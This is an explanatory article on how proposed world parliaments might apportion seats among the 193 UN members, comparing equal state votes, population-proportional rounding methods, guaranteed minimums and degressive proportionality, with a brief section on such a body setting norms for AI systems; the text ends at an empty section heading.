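# Seat apportionment and vote weighting in proposed world parliaments

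## The problem of weighting 193 states of very different size

A world parliament is a proposed assembly in which elected representatives of the world's people, rather than diplomats acting for governments, would debate global questions and perhaps one day legislate on them. Its designers must decide how many seats or votes each country gets, and countries differ in population far more than the provinces of most federations do. The 193 member states of the United Nations (UN) range from Tuvalu, a Pacific island state of about ten thousand people, to India, with almost one and a half billion. Designers have proposed equal votes for every state, seats in proportion to population, several compromises between these, and formulas that also count economic size.

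### Plans since the 1940s

The idea of a world parliament is older than the UN. The founders of the League of Nations considered a people's assembly, as the book chapter *A World Parliamentary Assembly* recounts, but detailed plans came only after the Second World War and the atomic bomb. In 1945 the British politician Ernest Bevin asked the House of Commons for a study of a world assembly elected directly by the people, and Albert Einstein made a similar appeal to the UN General Assembly in 1947. In 1948 the University of Chicago's chancellor, Robert Hutchins, and ten colleagues published a *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution*. According to the magazine Time, it gave voters one delegate for each million people, which would mean about 8,300 delegates at today's population. Farmer's *Plan for Representation in World Constituent Assembly at Geneva, 1950* used the same ratio and counted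 131 delegates for the United States. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn were more cautious in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958). They wanted to change representation in the General Assembly itself, as a condition for giving it any power to legislate. The US Congress had held hearings on world federation between 1948 and 1950, as *The Politics of World Federation* notes, but by 1958 the Cold War had set in and the opportunity had passed.

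Interest revived in the 1990s in a more modest form. The best-known current plan is the UN Parliamentary Assembly (UNPA), a body of elected representatives that would start out advisory and gain powers later. Its supporters model it on the European Parliament, which began in 1958 with 142 members drawn from national parliaments and moved to direct election in 1979. The General Assembly could probably create a UNPA as a subsidiary body under Article 22 of the UN Charter. This would likely take a two-thirds vote but, unlike a Charter amendment, would not need the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council. The Article 22 route matters for the weights because states with equal votes in the General Assembly would have to approve a body in which their votes might be unequal.

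The organisation now called Democracy Without Borders launched the campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly (UNPA) in 2007. According to an April 2026 copy of the UNPA Campaign's *Supporters* page, 735 sitting and 1,121 former members of parliament have endorsed it. In June 2026 a civil society declaration asked governments to consider a parliamentary body at the UN, according to the UNPA Campaign's *Civil society declaration on SDG16 backs a UN parliamentary body* (2026). The public is mildly favourable. The UNPA Campaign's *Global survey reinforces case for a UN Parliamentary Assembly* (2026) reports a poll in 101 countries in which 40% supported a "citizen-elected World Parliament to handle global issues", 27% opposed it and 33% were neutral. Opponents outnumbered supporters in 16 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Democracy Without Borders commissioned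 the poll, so an interested party chose the question, and the quoted wording does not say how seats would be allocated. A 2007 BBC poll asked some 12,000 people about a global parliament with votes based on population and the power to make binding policies. The lead was smaller, with about 37% likely to support it and 34% unlikely. The two polls differ in too many ways for this gap to prove much.

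### Why such a body might decide AI values

The argument behind the early plans for a world parliament also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), which those plans did not consider. *A World Parliamentary Assembly* describes a legitimacy gap, which opens when an organisation's decisions affect people's welfare and those people have little input into them. A few developers, chiefly in the United States and China, now decide what the most capable AI systems refuse to do, whom they obey and how they treat contested moral questions. Here, "AI values" means such norms, which settle how AI systems behave when people disagree. People in Nigeria, France or Tuvalu live with the results but have no vote on them, and a world parliament, even an advisory one, could give them one. Parliamentarians already treat AI as their business. In April 2026, a committee of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU),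 which has 183 member parliaments according to its *About us* page, adopted a motion in Istanbul. The motion, *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), calls for "urgent, informed and sustained parliamentary engagement" with AI. Leinen and Bummel (2024), in *A World Parliament*, discuss AI in a chapter on existential risks, alongside autonomous weapons and engineered pathogens. Letting a world assembly choose AI values would be a further step. How much the vote was worth to a Nigerian or a Tuvaluan would depend on how votes were weighted.

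### How unequal the states are

The UN publishes its population estimates in World Population Prospects and still presents the 2024 edition as its flagship report. Worldometer gives figures for 2026, with shares that imply a world total of about 8.3 billion. The table uses Worldometer's figures for the four largest of the six reference countries and round numbers for France and Tuvalu.

| Country | Population, 2026 (millions) | Share of world population | Multiple of Tuvalu's population |
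|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,476.6 | 17.79% | 147,700 |
| China | 1,412.9 | 17.02% | 141,300 |
| United States | 349.0 | 4.20% | 34,900 |
| Nigeria | 242.4 | 2.92% | 24,200 |
| France | about 67 | 0.81% | 6,700 |
| Tuvalu | about 0.01 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These shares are percentages of the world population, which includes people in places without their own UN seat, such as Taiwan. Each country's share of the 193 members' combined population would be slightly higher. The shares also change over time. In its FAQ, the UNPA Campaign still gives China about 20% of the seats under a purely proportional rule and India 17%, but India has since overtaken China. India's population is growing by 0.87% a year, while China's is shrinking by 0.22%. A founding treaty that listed seats by country would go out of date within a generation unless it also specified when to recount populations.

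India and China together have almost 35% of the world's people. With the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, they have just over half. The 128 least populous member states, close to two-thirds of the membership, have about 8%, by the UNPA Campaign's figures, and the remaining 58 or so have roughly 40%. India has almost 150,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, while the most populous state of the United States has about 70 times as many as the least populous one.

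A ratio like that makes proportional *apportionment* difficult, because apportionment means dividing a fixed number of seats among states in whole numbers. The campaign puts the upper limit for an assembly that can still work efficiently at between 700 and 900 members. With 800 seats, each would represent about 10.4 million people, and Tuvalu's proportional share would be roughly a thousandth of a seat. Rounding down would leave Tuvalu with no representative, while rounding up to one seat would give it about a thousand times its share. The assembly would need 830,000 seats for Tuvalu to earn one in strict proportion.

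### Seats, weight and power

Seats, votes and influence are easy to confuse, but an invented example helps distinguish them. Suppose the world has three states. A and B have 49 million people each, and C has 2 million. Their assembly allocates 100 votes in proportion to population, so A and B get 49 each and C gets 2.

An assembly could divide 100 votes among three states in the ratio 49, 49 and 2 by seating three delegates whose ballots carry those weights, or by seating 100 delegates with one vote each. Each state's *voting weight*, the number or share of votes that its delegation casts, is the same either way. But weights can take any value, so an assembly could in principle give Tuvalu 0.0001% of the votes, whereas it would have to round that share if it allocated whole seats. The members of a 49-person delegation can also disagree with one another, unlike a single delegate with 49 votes.

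*Voting power* is the probability that a voter or a delegation changes the outcome. A standard way to calculate it is to assume that every other voter independently has an equal chance of voting yes or no, and then count the share of cases in which the voter in question decides the result. This depends on the *quota*, the share of total votes that a decision needs. Suppose states A and B have 49 votes each, C has 2, and the quota is 51. Suppose also that each state practises *bloc voting*, in which all of its votes go the same way. No state can pass anything alone, but any two can pass anything together. Each state therefore decides the outcome when the other two disagree, which happens in two of the four possible cases. All three states have a voting power of one half, even though A and B each have 49% of the votes and C has 2%.

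If the quota rises to 67, A and B can pass a decision together, but neither can pass one with only C, because 49 and 2 make 51. C's votes never change the outcome, so its power drops to zero although its weight has not changed.

Under *individual voting* each delegate votes separately. With 100 delegates who all toss their own coins and a quota of 51, any one delegate is decisive when exactly 50 of the other 99 say yes. The chance of that is

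C(99, 50) / 2⁹⁹ ≈ 0.08,

where C(99, 50) is the number of ways to pick 50 delegates out of 99. It is the same for a delegate from A as for one from C. A now has 49 such delegates and C has two, so influence follows the number of seats again.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people and of votes | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Power of the state, bloc voting, quota 51 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Power of the state, bloc voting, quota 67 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
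| Power of one delegate, individual voting, quota 51 | 8% | 8% | 8% |

In a less comfortable variant, A's 49 delegates vote as a bloc while the 51 from B and C decide individually. A can then pass a decision with the support of only two of those 51, and it can block one unless all 51 vote in favour. A therefore wins practically every time with less than half of the votes.

This matters for real plans because some governments could control their delegates more tightly than others. The UNPA Campaign intends delegates to vote individually "and not en bloc", and it suggests secret ballots, seating by political group and a ban on governments recalling delegates in mid-term. It also concedes that delegates from autocratic states may to some degree follow instructions. *A World Parliamentary Assembly* asks how one could stop China from sending only card-carrying members of the Communist Party, and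 it has no easy answer for the assembly's early years. India and China have nearly the same population, so any rule based only on population would give them nearly the same number of seats. If India's delegates split along party lines and China's did not, the two delegations would have rather different voting power.

The calculation in the example treats each vote as a coin toss, but real delegates have allies and party lines, so it describes the voting rules and not the politics. Three states are also an extreme case. When there are many states and none is far larger than the others, power under bloc voting is usually much closer to weight. The actual list of 193 includes two states far larger than the others, so the gap between power and weight has to be calculated for each scheme and each quota.

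### Two kinds of equality

The competing formulas are based on two principles that most people accept when they hear them separately. Equality of persons means every human being counts the same, so a state's votes follow its population. Equality of states means every self-governing state counts the same, whatever its size. The UN Charter builds on this second principle in its reference to the sovereign equality of UN members. The UNPA Campaign calls the two principles "one person, one vote" and "one state, one vote".

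Equality of states and equality of persons conflict sharply because the populations in the table differ so much. Under equality of states, each member has 1/193 of the votes, or 0.52%, so one Tuvaluan carries the same weight as almost 150,000 Indians. Under equality of persons, an Indian and a Tuvaluan carry the same weight, but India has 17.8% of the votes and Tuvalu has almost none. A compromise, such as the European Parliament's practice of giving smaller states more seats per person, requires deciding how much of each principle to give up. The campaign favours a compromise of this sort but proposes no exact figures and leaves the allocation of seats to international negotiations.

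## One vote for each state

Each member of the UN General Assembly, from India to Tuvalu, has one vote, or 0.52% of the total. A world parliament could keep this equality by giving every state the same number of delegates. Four per state would make 772 seats, within the 700 to 900 that campaigners consider workable, and the delegates could vote individually. Each Indian delegate would represent 369 million people, and each Tuvaluan delegate about 2,300.

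### The rule in the Charter

Article 18(1) of the United Nations Charter gives each member of the General Assembly one vote. This reflects Article 2(1), which bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". *Sovereign equality* means that states have the same legal standing whatever their size or wealth, and that none has authority over another. The UNPA Campaign's *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?* traces the idea to the Peace of Westphalia of 1648. Under Article 19, a member loses its vote if it falls two full years behind on its dues, unless the Assembly accepts that it could not pay.

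Most decisions need a simple majority of the members "present and voting", while important questions need two-thirds. Article 18(2) lists these questions, including the budget, the admission and expulsion of members, and recommendations on peace and security. AI is not on the list, but under Article 18(3) a simple majority can add new categories. If every member voted, 97 states could therefore require 129 votes for any decision on AI values.

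### What the rule does with today's populations

The most extreme cases come from ranking the members by population and counting up from the smallest. The table does this with 2026 figures from Worldometer's *population by country*, assuming that all 193 members vote yes or no.

| Least populous members | What they can do together | Combined population | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
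| 65 | Block a two-thirds decision | 78.0 million | 0.94% |
| 97 | Pass a simple-majority decision | 285.3 million | 3.4% |
| 129 | Pass a two-thirds decision | 726.9 million | 8.8% |

The 65 states have fewer people between them than Germany, the 97 have fewer than Indonesia, and the 129 have less than half as many as India.

The UNPA Campaign's figure of about 8% for the 128 least populous members' share of the world's population dates from the early 2010s, when they had 11.2% of the world's economic output. Their population share is now 8.5%. The campaign counts these 128 members as two-thirds of the votes, but two-thirds of 193 is 128.67, so 129 votes are needed when every member votes. For the same reason, 64 opponents can block a two-thirds decision only if at least two other members abstain or stay away. The ten most populous members have 5.2% of the votes and about 57% of the world's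 people; their population share was 59% in the campaign's figures.

These numbers are limits and do not describe how states vote. The 65 least populous states include Qatar, Eritrea, Luxembourg, Jamaica and Mongolia, which have little in common except their small populations.

For individuals, the comparison is a matter of dividing each state's vote by its population. A resident of Tuvalu has (1/193) ÷ 9,362 of the Assembly's votes, and a resident of India has (1/193) ÷ 1,476,625,576. The 1/193 cancels, which leaves

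1,476,625,576 / 9,362 ≈ 157,700.

One Tuvaluan thus carries the weight of about 157,700 Indians. (Rounding Tuvalu's population up to ten thousand gives the slightly lower ratio of almost 150,000.)

| Country | Share of votes | Share of votes ÷ share of world population | Weight of one resident (India = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.52% | 0.03 | 1 |
| China | 0.52% | 0.03 | 1.05 |
| United States | 0.52% | 0.12 | 4.2 |
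| Nigeria | 0.52% | 0.18 | 6.1 |
| France | 0.52% | 0.64 | 22 |
| Tuvalu | 0.52% | 4,600 | 157,700 |

Even France, a large state by European standards, has more voting power per person than Nigeria or the United States. A country with about 43 million inhabitants would have a share of votes equal to its share of population. Only about three dozen members are larger. The other 150 or so would lose voting share if the Assembly switched to strict proportionality, and they are more than enough to defeat a Charter amendment.

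Equal weights also mean equal voting power, whatever the quota. If the other 192 members each vote yes or no by coin toss and the quota is a simple majority of 97, a state decides the outcome when the others split 96 to 96. The chance of that is C(192, 96) / 2¹⁹² ≈ 0.058, so India and Tuvalu each have a voting power of about 5.8%.

### The argument from sovereign equality

The case for equal votes rests on the premises that states are equal in law, that peoples have a right to self-determination, and that small states need protection from domination by large ones.

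The premise that states are legally equal is easy to accept, but it does little to justify equal votes. A company's shareholders are equal before the law but vote in proportion to their shares. The Charter itself combines sovereign equality with very unequal votes. Under Article 23 five states have permanent seats on the Security Council, and under Article 27 any one of them can veto a non-procedural decision. The UNPA Campaign considers this a blatant contradiction of Article 2(1), but it need not be one if states can agree by treaty to unequal votes and remain legal equals. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have done so since 1944. Tuvalu would be no less sovereign after signing a treaty that gave India more seats in a world parliament, so equal votes need some further justification.

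Self-determination might justify equal votes, since Article 1(2) of the UN Charter refers to the "equal rights and self-determination of peoples". But the Assembly gives votes to states, and peoples and states do not coincide. Nigeria has hundreds of ethnic groups and one vote. Czechs and Slovaks shared one vote until Czechoslovakia split in 1993 and have had two since, although the split added no people. As the book chapter *The General Assembly* points out, the rule rewards states for splitting and penalises them for merging. Manno (1966), in *Selective Weighted Voting in the UN General Assembly*, suggested softening the penalty in a weighted Assembly by letting states that merged keep their combined votes for three years and then lose at most 10% a year. The chapter also suggests that equal votes might discourage countries from granting independence to their territories. That seems doubtful,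 because the parent country would keep its vote and its share would fall only from 1/193 to 1/194.

Self-determination supports Tuvalu's claim to govern itself, but it does not establish how large a share Tuvalu should have in governing everybody through a world parliament.

A more promising version of the premise appeals to diversity. According to *The General Assembly*, nations differ in culture, government and experience in ways that population figures cannot capture, and minorities may notice things that the majority has missed. The Assembly's record on colonialism gives this some support. It identified 74 non-self-governing territories in 1946 and then pressed the colonial powers for timetables to independence. African membership grew from four states in 1945 to 42 in 1969, which gave formerly colonised peoples a stronger voice than they would have had if votes were weighted by population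 or wealth. Still, this is mainly an argument for giving every state a seat and time to speak. Tuvalu does not need as many votes as India to tell the assembly how rising seas or a badly designed AI system would affect it.

Domination by large states is a more serious worry. If votes followed population, India and China would have almost 35% of them, enough to block any decision that required two-thirds. No group of small states could do the same. Equal votes remove this danger, but they give small states more than the power to stop decisions that would harm them, which is all they need for protection. They also let 129 states with less than 9% of the world's people impose decisions on 64 states with about nine-tenths of them. Narrower safeguards include Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state",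 and a states' chamber beside a people's chamber, which could let small states block decisions without letting them pass any alone.

Equal votes have not always prevented domination, either. *The General Assembly* recounts that in the Assembly's first decade, the United States and its allies in Europe and Latin America easily made up more than half of the membership. The Soviet Union could not win there, and it used its Security Council veto some 80 times in that decade, mostly against applications for membership. A great power with many small allies can do very well under equal votes. It may even do better than under proportional ones, since Tuvalu's vote is presumably easier to win than India's.

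### The US Senate as a precedent

Defenders of equal votes can cite the US Senate, in which every state has two seats regardless of population, but *The General Assembly* treats the Senate as a warning. Wyoming's half a million people have as many senators as California's 39 million, a population ratio of about 70 to 1.

The General Assembly's ratio of 157,700 to 1 is more than two thousand times the Senate's 70 to 1, so even if the Senate's ratio is tolerable, it is a poor guide to whether the Assembly's is. The Senate would be as unequal as the Assembly if Wyoming had about 250 inhabitants. The Senate also shares lawmaking with the House of Representatives, whose seats are apportioned by population, while the General Assembly has no chamber beside it that represents people. Senators from small states therefore cannot legislate alone, although the Senate can approve treaties without the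 House, as it did with the UN Charter in 1945.

### Resolutions that rarely bind

A practical reply is that the weights hardly matter, because the Assembly mostly gives advice. Article 10 allows it to discuss questions and make recommendations, whereas under Article 25 members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. By 2018 the Assembly had passed more than 18,000 resolutions, and *The General Assembly* judges that the vast majority had no tangible effect. India, for example, can ignore a recommendation that a coalition of very small states passes over its opposition.

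This is a fair reply to the most alarming figures, but it has exceptions, the clearest of which is the budget. Under Article 17 the Assembly approves the budget and divides the cost among the members, who must pay. In 2019–2021 the 129 members with the lowest contributions together paid 1.633% of the total, less than Spain alone paid, and their votes would have been enough to pass the budget.

Recommendations can also gain force over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was only a resolution when 48 of the 58 members endorsed it in 1948, but it led to two binding covenants in 1966. But the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 nations supported in 2017, doesn't bind any of the nuclear powers, because none of them signed it. An Assembly majority for a set of AI values would face the same difficulty if the United States and China, where the leading developers are, voted against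 it.

More importantly, the reply justifies equal votes only while the body has little power. Miguel d'Escoto Brockmann of Nicaragua, the Assembly's president in 2008–09, wanted its resolutions to become binding. The UNPA Campaign objected that strengthening the Assembly substantially would be "out of order" without a fundamental reform to reduce the imbalance. The same problem would arise for a UNPA as it gained powers. Its founders might accept equal votes because it had little power at first, but once it became powerful, small states would have the votes to keep the rule.

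### Whether equal votes keep the Assembly weak

*The General Assembly* goes further and argues that equal votes help to explain why the Assembly has so little power. Large states can lose any vote there. Giving it binding powers would require a Charter amendment, which any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block. No large state will agree to such powers while states with a small fraction of the world's people could use them against it. Meanwhile, large states take important business to bodies where they have more influence. *The General Assembly* concludes that the Assembly will never become a legislature unless votes roughly correspond to size.

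The evidence for this trade-off comes mostly from economic policy. The UN's Economic and Social Council also gives each of its members one vote. According to the chapter, small developing countries had an outsize influence there, and larger members responded by working through the IMF and the World Bank, where economic size affects voting power. The leaders of both institutions largely ignored the Assembly's resolutions calling for a "New International Economic Order".

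Governments founded the IMF and the World Bank in 1944, a year before they signed the UN Charter, so large states cannot have created them to escape the Assembly. Large states may have come to prefer the two institutions later, as the Assembly filled with small states. But the chapter gives other reasons for the Council's decline, including the two institutions' financial independence and a series of large UN conferences in the 1990s that drew debate away from it.

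The Assembly may also have been given equal votes because it was meant to be weak. Grenville Clark, co-author of *World Peace Through World Law*, thought that the Big Four powers of 1945 intended the Assembly mainly to advise the Security Council. If so, they could concede equal votes without losing much power. *The General Assembly* takes the same view and suggests that the rule may even have been a deliberate attempt to weaken the body. Equal votes could still have helped to keep the Assembly weak afterwards. But if the great powers never wanted a strong Assembly, changing the voting weights would not by itself make them want one.

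The early history of the Assembly is probably better evidence for the trade-off than the IMF is. In 1950, the United States backed the "Uniting for Peace" resolution, which allowed the Assembly to recommend collective measures, including armed force, when a veto kept the Security Council from acting. The United States could still count on a majority in the Assembly then, so a large state was willing to strengthen the Assembly when it expected to win there. It lost that majority after 16 new members joined in 1955 and 22 more in 1960–61. This is only one case, however, and even this resolution gave the Assembly no power to bind anyone.

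Manno, a statistician at the US Census Bureau, proposed a compromise in which the Assembly would weight votes only on selected kinds of decision and keep equal votes for the rest. New programmes below some limit, such as $1 million or 1% of the last budget, could still be approved by equal votes. UN members never adopted the idea, so nobody knows whether large states would give more power to an Assembly in which their votes reflected their size.

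## Seats in proportion to population

The most direct way to make votes reflect size is to give each state seats in proportion to its population. In an assembly of 800, India would get about 142 seats and China about 136, while about 70 states would get none.

### The argument from the equality of persons

If every person counts the same, each should have an equal share of a representative's vote. That share shrinks as the representative's constituency grows, so every representative must have the same number of constituents.

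James Madison, one of the framers of the US Constitution, argued that states should vote in the same proportion as their citizens would "if the people of all the states were collectively met". If all 8.3 billion people could meet and vote in one place, hardly anyone would suggest giving each Tuvaluan 157,700 votes. In *How to Stop America*, the British journalist George Monbiot calls for the same equality in a directly elected world parliament, where a resident of Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, would have the same potential influence as a resident of Washington.

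The argument assumes that representatives represent people rather than countries. In *Fair Representation in the European Parliament*, Balinski and Young (1981) explain that governments settled the number of seats by bargaining while delegations stood together for national interests. Members then formed transnational parties and, according to Balinski and Young, stopped voting in national blocs. After that, it was hard to justify one member representing about 382,000 Greeks and another 759,000 Germans.

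China's 1.4 billion people have the same moral claim to seats in a world parliament as anybody else, but they cannot freely choose their representatives, so counting them might mainly give their government more weight. Leaving them out would penalise them for a system they did not choose. Monbiot proposes a parliament in which every adult would have one vote. He would also reform the General Assembly, weighting each government's vote by its country's population and by how democratic the country is. He hopes the promise of more weight in the Assembly would persuade autocratic governments to allow the parliamentary election.

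Equality of persons also leaves open which persons to count. Balinski and Young leave legislators to decide whether to count voters or inhabitants, and whether to include non-citizens and citizens living abroad. Counting only adults would give fewer seats to countries where children make up a large share of the population, such as Nigeria.

### Dividing 800 seats

The calculation starts with the average number of people per seat. With a world population of about 8,300 million, this is

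8,300 million / 800 = 10.375 million.

Dividing each country's population by this number gives its exact share of the seats. India's is 1,476.6 / 10.375 = 142.32. Each country must have a whole number of delegates, but rounding every share to the nearest whole number may not produce the right total. Balinski and Young found that the European Parliament's 434 seats became 435 when they rounded this way.

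A *divisor method* solves this by adjusting the number of people per seat. In the version that the American senator Daniel Webster suggested in 1832, also known as the Sainte-Laguë method, the steps are:

1. Divide every population by the average number of people per seat.
2. Round each result to the nearest whole number and add up the seats.
3. If the total is too high, raise the divisor. If it is too low, lower the divisor. Repeat until the total is right.

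The world total includes people outside the 193 member states, so a divisor of 10.375 million fills slightly fewer than 800 seats. A complete calculation would use a divisor of about 10.3 million, which could add a seat to some of the figures in the middle column below.

| Country | Exact share of 800 seats | Seats after rounding | Seats if every state gets at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 142.32 | 142 | 130 |
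| China | 136.18 | 136 | 124 |
| United States | 33.64 | 34 | 31 |
| Nigeria | 23.36 | 23 | 21 |
| France | 6.46 | 6 | 6 |
| Tuvalu | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

Other rounding methods have worse flaws. Alexander Hamilton's method gives each state the whole number in its exact share, then gives the leftover seats to the states with the largest fractions. *A Problem of Fair Division* (Balinski and Young, 1976) recounts how, in 1881, the chief clerk of the US Census Office noticed that this method gave Alabama eight seats in a House of 299 but only seven in a House of 300. The method can also take a seat from a state whose population has grown and give it to one whose population has shrunk. India's population is growing and China's is shrinking, so a world parliament should avoid a rule that can do this.

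Thomas Jefferson's method also adjusts the divisor but always rounds down, which favours large states. Under the 1980 US census, it would have given California 48 seats, although its proportional share was 45.653. The bias would be far more visible in a world parliament, where, on 2026 population figures, India would get roughly 155 seats and China 149, and about half of all member states would get none.

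Balinski and Young point out that no apportionment method can always give every state its exact share of seats rounded up or down and also guarantee that a growing state never loses a seat to a shrinking one. Webster's method always meets the second condition, and it broke the first in fewer than one in a thousand simulated US apportionments. It also favours neither large nor small states on average, which makes it the natural choice if the aim is to treat persons equally.

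### The cost of guaranteeing one seat

Under Webster's method, a state needs roughly 5.2 million people, half the average per seat, to round up to one seat. About 70 member states fall short, which would leave around 100 million people without a representative from their own country. The US Constitution addresses the same problem on a smaller scale by guaranteeing each state at least one member of the House of Representatives.

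If a world parliament made the same promise, it would have to take about 70 of its 800 seats from the larger states, leaving them 730. India's allocation would fall from 142.3 seats to about 130 (142.3 × 730/800), and the other large states would also lose about 9% of their seats. The assembly could instead grow by 70 seats to 870, still under the UNPA Campaign's upper limit of 900. India would then keep its 142 seats, but its share of the votes would fall by almost as much.

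Guaranteeing every state one seat is a small concession, but it would stop India and China from blocking, on their own, decisions that need a two-thirds majority. In an assembly of 800, that majority takes 534 votes, so 267 members can prevent it. India and China would have 278 seats between them if seats were strictly proportional to population. With the guarantee, they would have 254 and need 13 more votes.

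The guarantee makes an even larger difference for individuals. Tuvalu's one seat would represent 9,362 people and each Indian seat about 11.4 million, so a Tuvaluan would have about 1,200 times an Indian's weight. That is far below the General Assembly's ratio of 157,700, but even a guarantee of one seat per state, the smallest possible in whole seats, departs greatly from equality of persons.

Balinski and Young accept minimum seats but insist that a treaty fix them in advance. They warn against the tempting alternative of promising that no state will ever lose a seat. If the assembly then kept its size, seats would stop following population as populations shifted. If it kept adding seats to restore the proportions, it would grow without limit. The European Parliament itself asked for a promise of this kind in a 1975 resolution, when Luxembourg had six seats and 357,000 people. Balinski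 and Young calculated that a parliament in which six seats were Luxembourg's proportional share would need upwards of 3,000 members. (Giving every state a fixed number of seats and then sharing out the rest by population is a different and more generous device than a guaranteed minimum.)

### Constituencies that cross borders

Rounding leaves some states without seats only because the assembly allocates seats to states. George Monbiot's book *The Age of Consent* (2003) avoids the problem by allocating them to constituencies. It proposes 600 representatives, "each with a constituency of 10 million people", as quoted in Fifth International's *George Monbiot*, a hostile review from the revolutionary left. The constituencies would cross national borders. The economist Meghnad Desai, who reviewed the book in Times Higher Education's *Utopia* (2003), takes this to apply at least to nations with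 fewer than 10 million people. Desai writes of 10 million voters per constituency, but 600 times 10 million is 6 billion, close to the entire world population in 2003, including children. At today's population, 600 constituencies would have about 13.8 million people each.

Monbiot also wants members to be independent of their governments. He imagines the United States threatening to cut aid to Yemen unless a Yemeni member changes her policies. She could reply that her decisions have nothing to do with Yemen's government. That probably would not stop the threat, since the United States could still punish the country. But the reply would be more credible from a member whose constituency covered parts of several countries, because no single government could claim her as its representative.

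*Constitution for the Federation of Earth*, by Martin, describes a draft world constitution of the same name that uses a similar design. Martin is president of the World Constitution and Parliament Association, which sponsors the draft. Voters would directly elect the 1,000 members of the House of Peoples in 1,000 districts that Martin describes as "substantially equal in population". At today's population, a district would hold about 8.3 million people. India would account for the equivalent of 178 districts, China for 170, the United States for 42, Nigeria for 29, France for 8 and Tuvalu for about a thousandth of one.

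Equal districts treat people more equally than any allocation of seats to states, because nobody gains or loses when a state's share is rounded to whole seats. They do much less to represent small states as states. The Pacific island members other than Papua New Guinea have fewer than 3 million people between them, so even together they would need several million people from neighbouring countries to fill a district. Tuvaluans would be about one in 900 of its inhabitants. They would have a representative, but candidates could safely ignore them. A group of small states might prefer to share a seat and fill it in turn, which would occasionally give Tuvalu its own delegate.

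Whoever draws the boundaries can also help one party or divide an ethnic minority between districts. Cross-border districts also do not fit the most likely way of starting a world parliament. Under the UNPA Campaign's plan, national parliaments would initially choose the delegates from among their own members, but a district that spans four countries has no parliament to choose for it. Monbiot had a different objection to choosing delegates this way. In a 2007 column in Dawn, he compared it to filling a national parliament with local councillors and argued that it would damage the assembly's legitimacy. He supported the campaign anyway, because he thought an indirectly chosen assembly might be the only realistic way to get an elected one.

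A lottery needs no constituencies. The Global Assembly of 2021, a citizens' assembly of 100 people on the climate crisis, used a population-weighted lottery to find its members. In an ideal lottery of this type, every person on Earth has the same chance of selection, so India can expect about 18 of the 100 places and China 17. Tuvalu would almost always be left out, getting a member about once in 9,000 assemblies. Without elections, people also cannot vote out a member who serves them badly. This matters less for an advisory assembly that meets once than for a permanent parliament.

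### Whether India and China would dominate

The usual objection to proportional seats is that a few very large countries would control the assembly. India and China together would have almost 35% of the seats, and the seven most populous countries would have about 409 of 800. A simple majority is 401, so those seven could outvote the other 186 countries combined.

Asked about domination by India and China, the Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly argues that strict proportionality would marginalise the overwhelming majority of countries and is not a valid democratic option "at this time". But it adds that delegates would vote individually. Most of them would probably sit with conservatives, liberals, socialists or greens from other countries, according to the Carnegie Council's *A United Nations Parliamentary Assembly Could Drive Global Innovation*.

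This is a good reply to the fear of a large-state coalition. The seven most populous countries lose their majority if nine of their 409 delegates break ranks, and India and China lose the power to block a two-thirds decision if 12 of their 278 do. Parties in democracies rarely keep such discipline across hundreds of members, and these seven countries have no common party. India and China are also rivals with a disputed border. There are probably few questions on which all their delegates would agree with one another and disagree with most of the world.

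The reply fails when one large delegation votes together and the others do not. Suppose that all 136 Chinese delegates vote the same way, whether from conviction or because their government instructs them. They then need only 265 of the other 664 delegates for a simple majority, so they could pass a measure that about 60% of the others opposed. If India's 142 delegates split evenly, India would have no such advantage despite its larger population. Individual voting by the other delegates may even help a disciplined bloc, because it leaves the bloc with no organised opponent.

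Representatives from one country can vote as a bloc without instructions if they share interests. If an assembly voted on payments from rich countries to poor ones, or on rules that would cost one country's largest industry billions, socialists and conservatives from the same country might well vote together. Balinski and Young could point to members of the European Parliament who voted across national lines, but its ten member countries had already agreed to share a market and many of its rules. Countries in a world parliament would start with much less in common, so early votes would probably follow national lines more often.

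The objection that India and China would dominate is also weaker than it seems. They would have 35% of the seats because they have 35% of the people, and it is not usually considered domination when a large group of voters has a large share of the vote. Their weight becomes a problem if their delegates vote as two national blocs, or if the parliament decides matters that smaller peoples should settle for themselves. Limiting what the parliament may decide addresses the second problem without changing anyone's weight.

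### What publics prefer

Few polls have covered how a world parliament should share out its seats. The 2007 BBC poll did mention votes based on population. Supporters had a small lead overall, but only 14.4% of respondents were very likely to support such a parliament, while 19.1% were very unlikely to. Opposition was strongest in the United States and Australia. The poll is almost twenty years old, and its question combined population-based votes with binding powers, so the results don't show which one respondents disliked.

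A more recent survey for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation, found more support. In 13 of 15 countries, people who strongly or somewhat approved of creating a world parliament clearly outnumbered those who opposed it, according to the Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly. But people who approve of a world parliament can still reject a particular division of its seats, especially once they learn how many their own country would get.

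Survey experiments are better suited to the question of design. Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera (2022), in *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations*, report a conjoint experiment in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States, in which respondents compared hypothetical versions of the UN. Nine features of the UN's authority and representation varied independently and at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one raised or lowered support. They could not have done this with a single question about a complete package. They found widespread support for keeping or increasing the UN's authority, and for giving more control to bodies that represent citizens directly.

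That is encouraging for an elected parliament, but less so for agreement on how to divide its seats. Preferences also depended on whether a reform would give the respondent's own country more or less influence. Proportional seats would raise India's share of the votes from 0.5% in the General Assembly to almost 18%, and would cut the shares of about 150 other members. If people judge the formula partly by what their country gains, most of the world's people might favour it even if the public in most states opposed it.

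## Giving smaller states more seats per person

The European Parliament uses a compromise called *degressive proportionality*, which the UNPA Campaign also favours. Larger states get at least as many seats as smaller ones, but each of their seats represents more people. An 800-seat assembly could satisfy this principle by giving India 140 seats or only five, so most of the disagreement is about how much to favour smaller states.

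### Two conditions and a rounding problem

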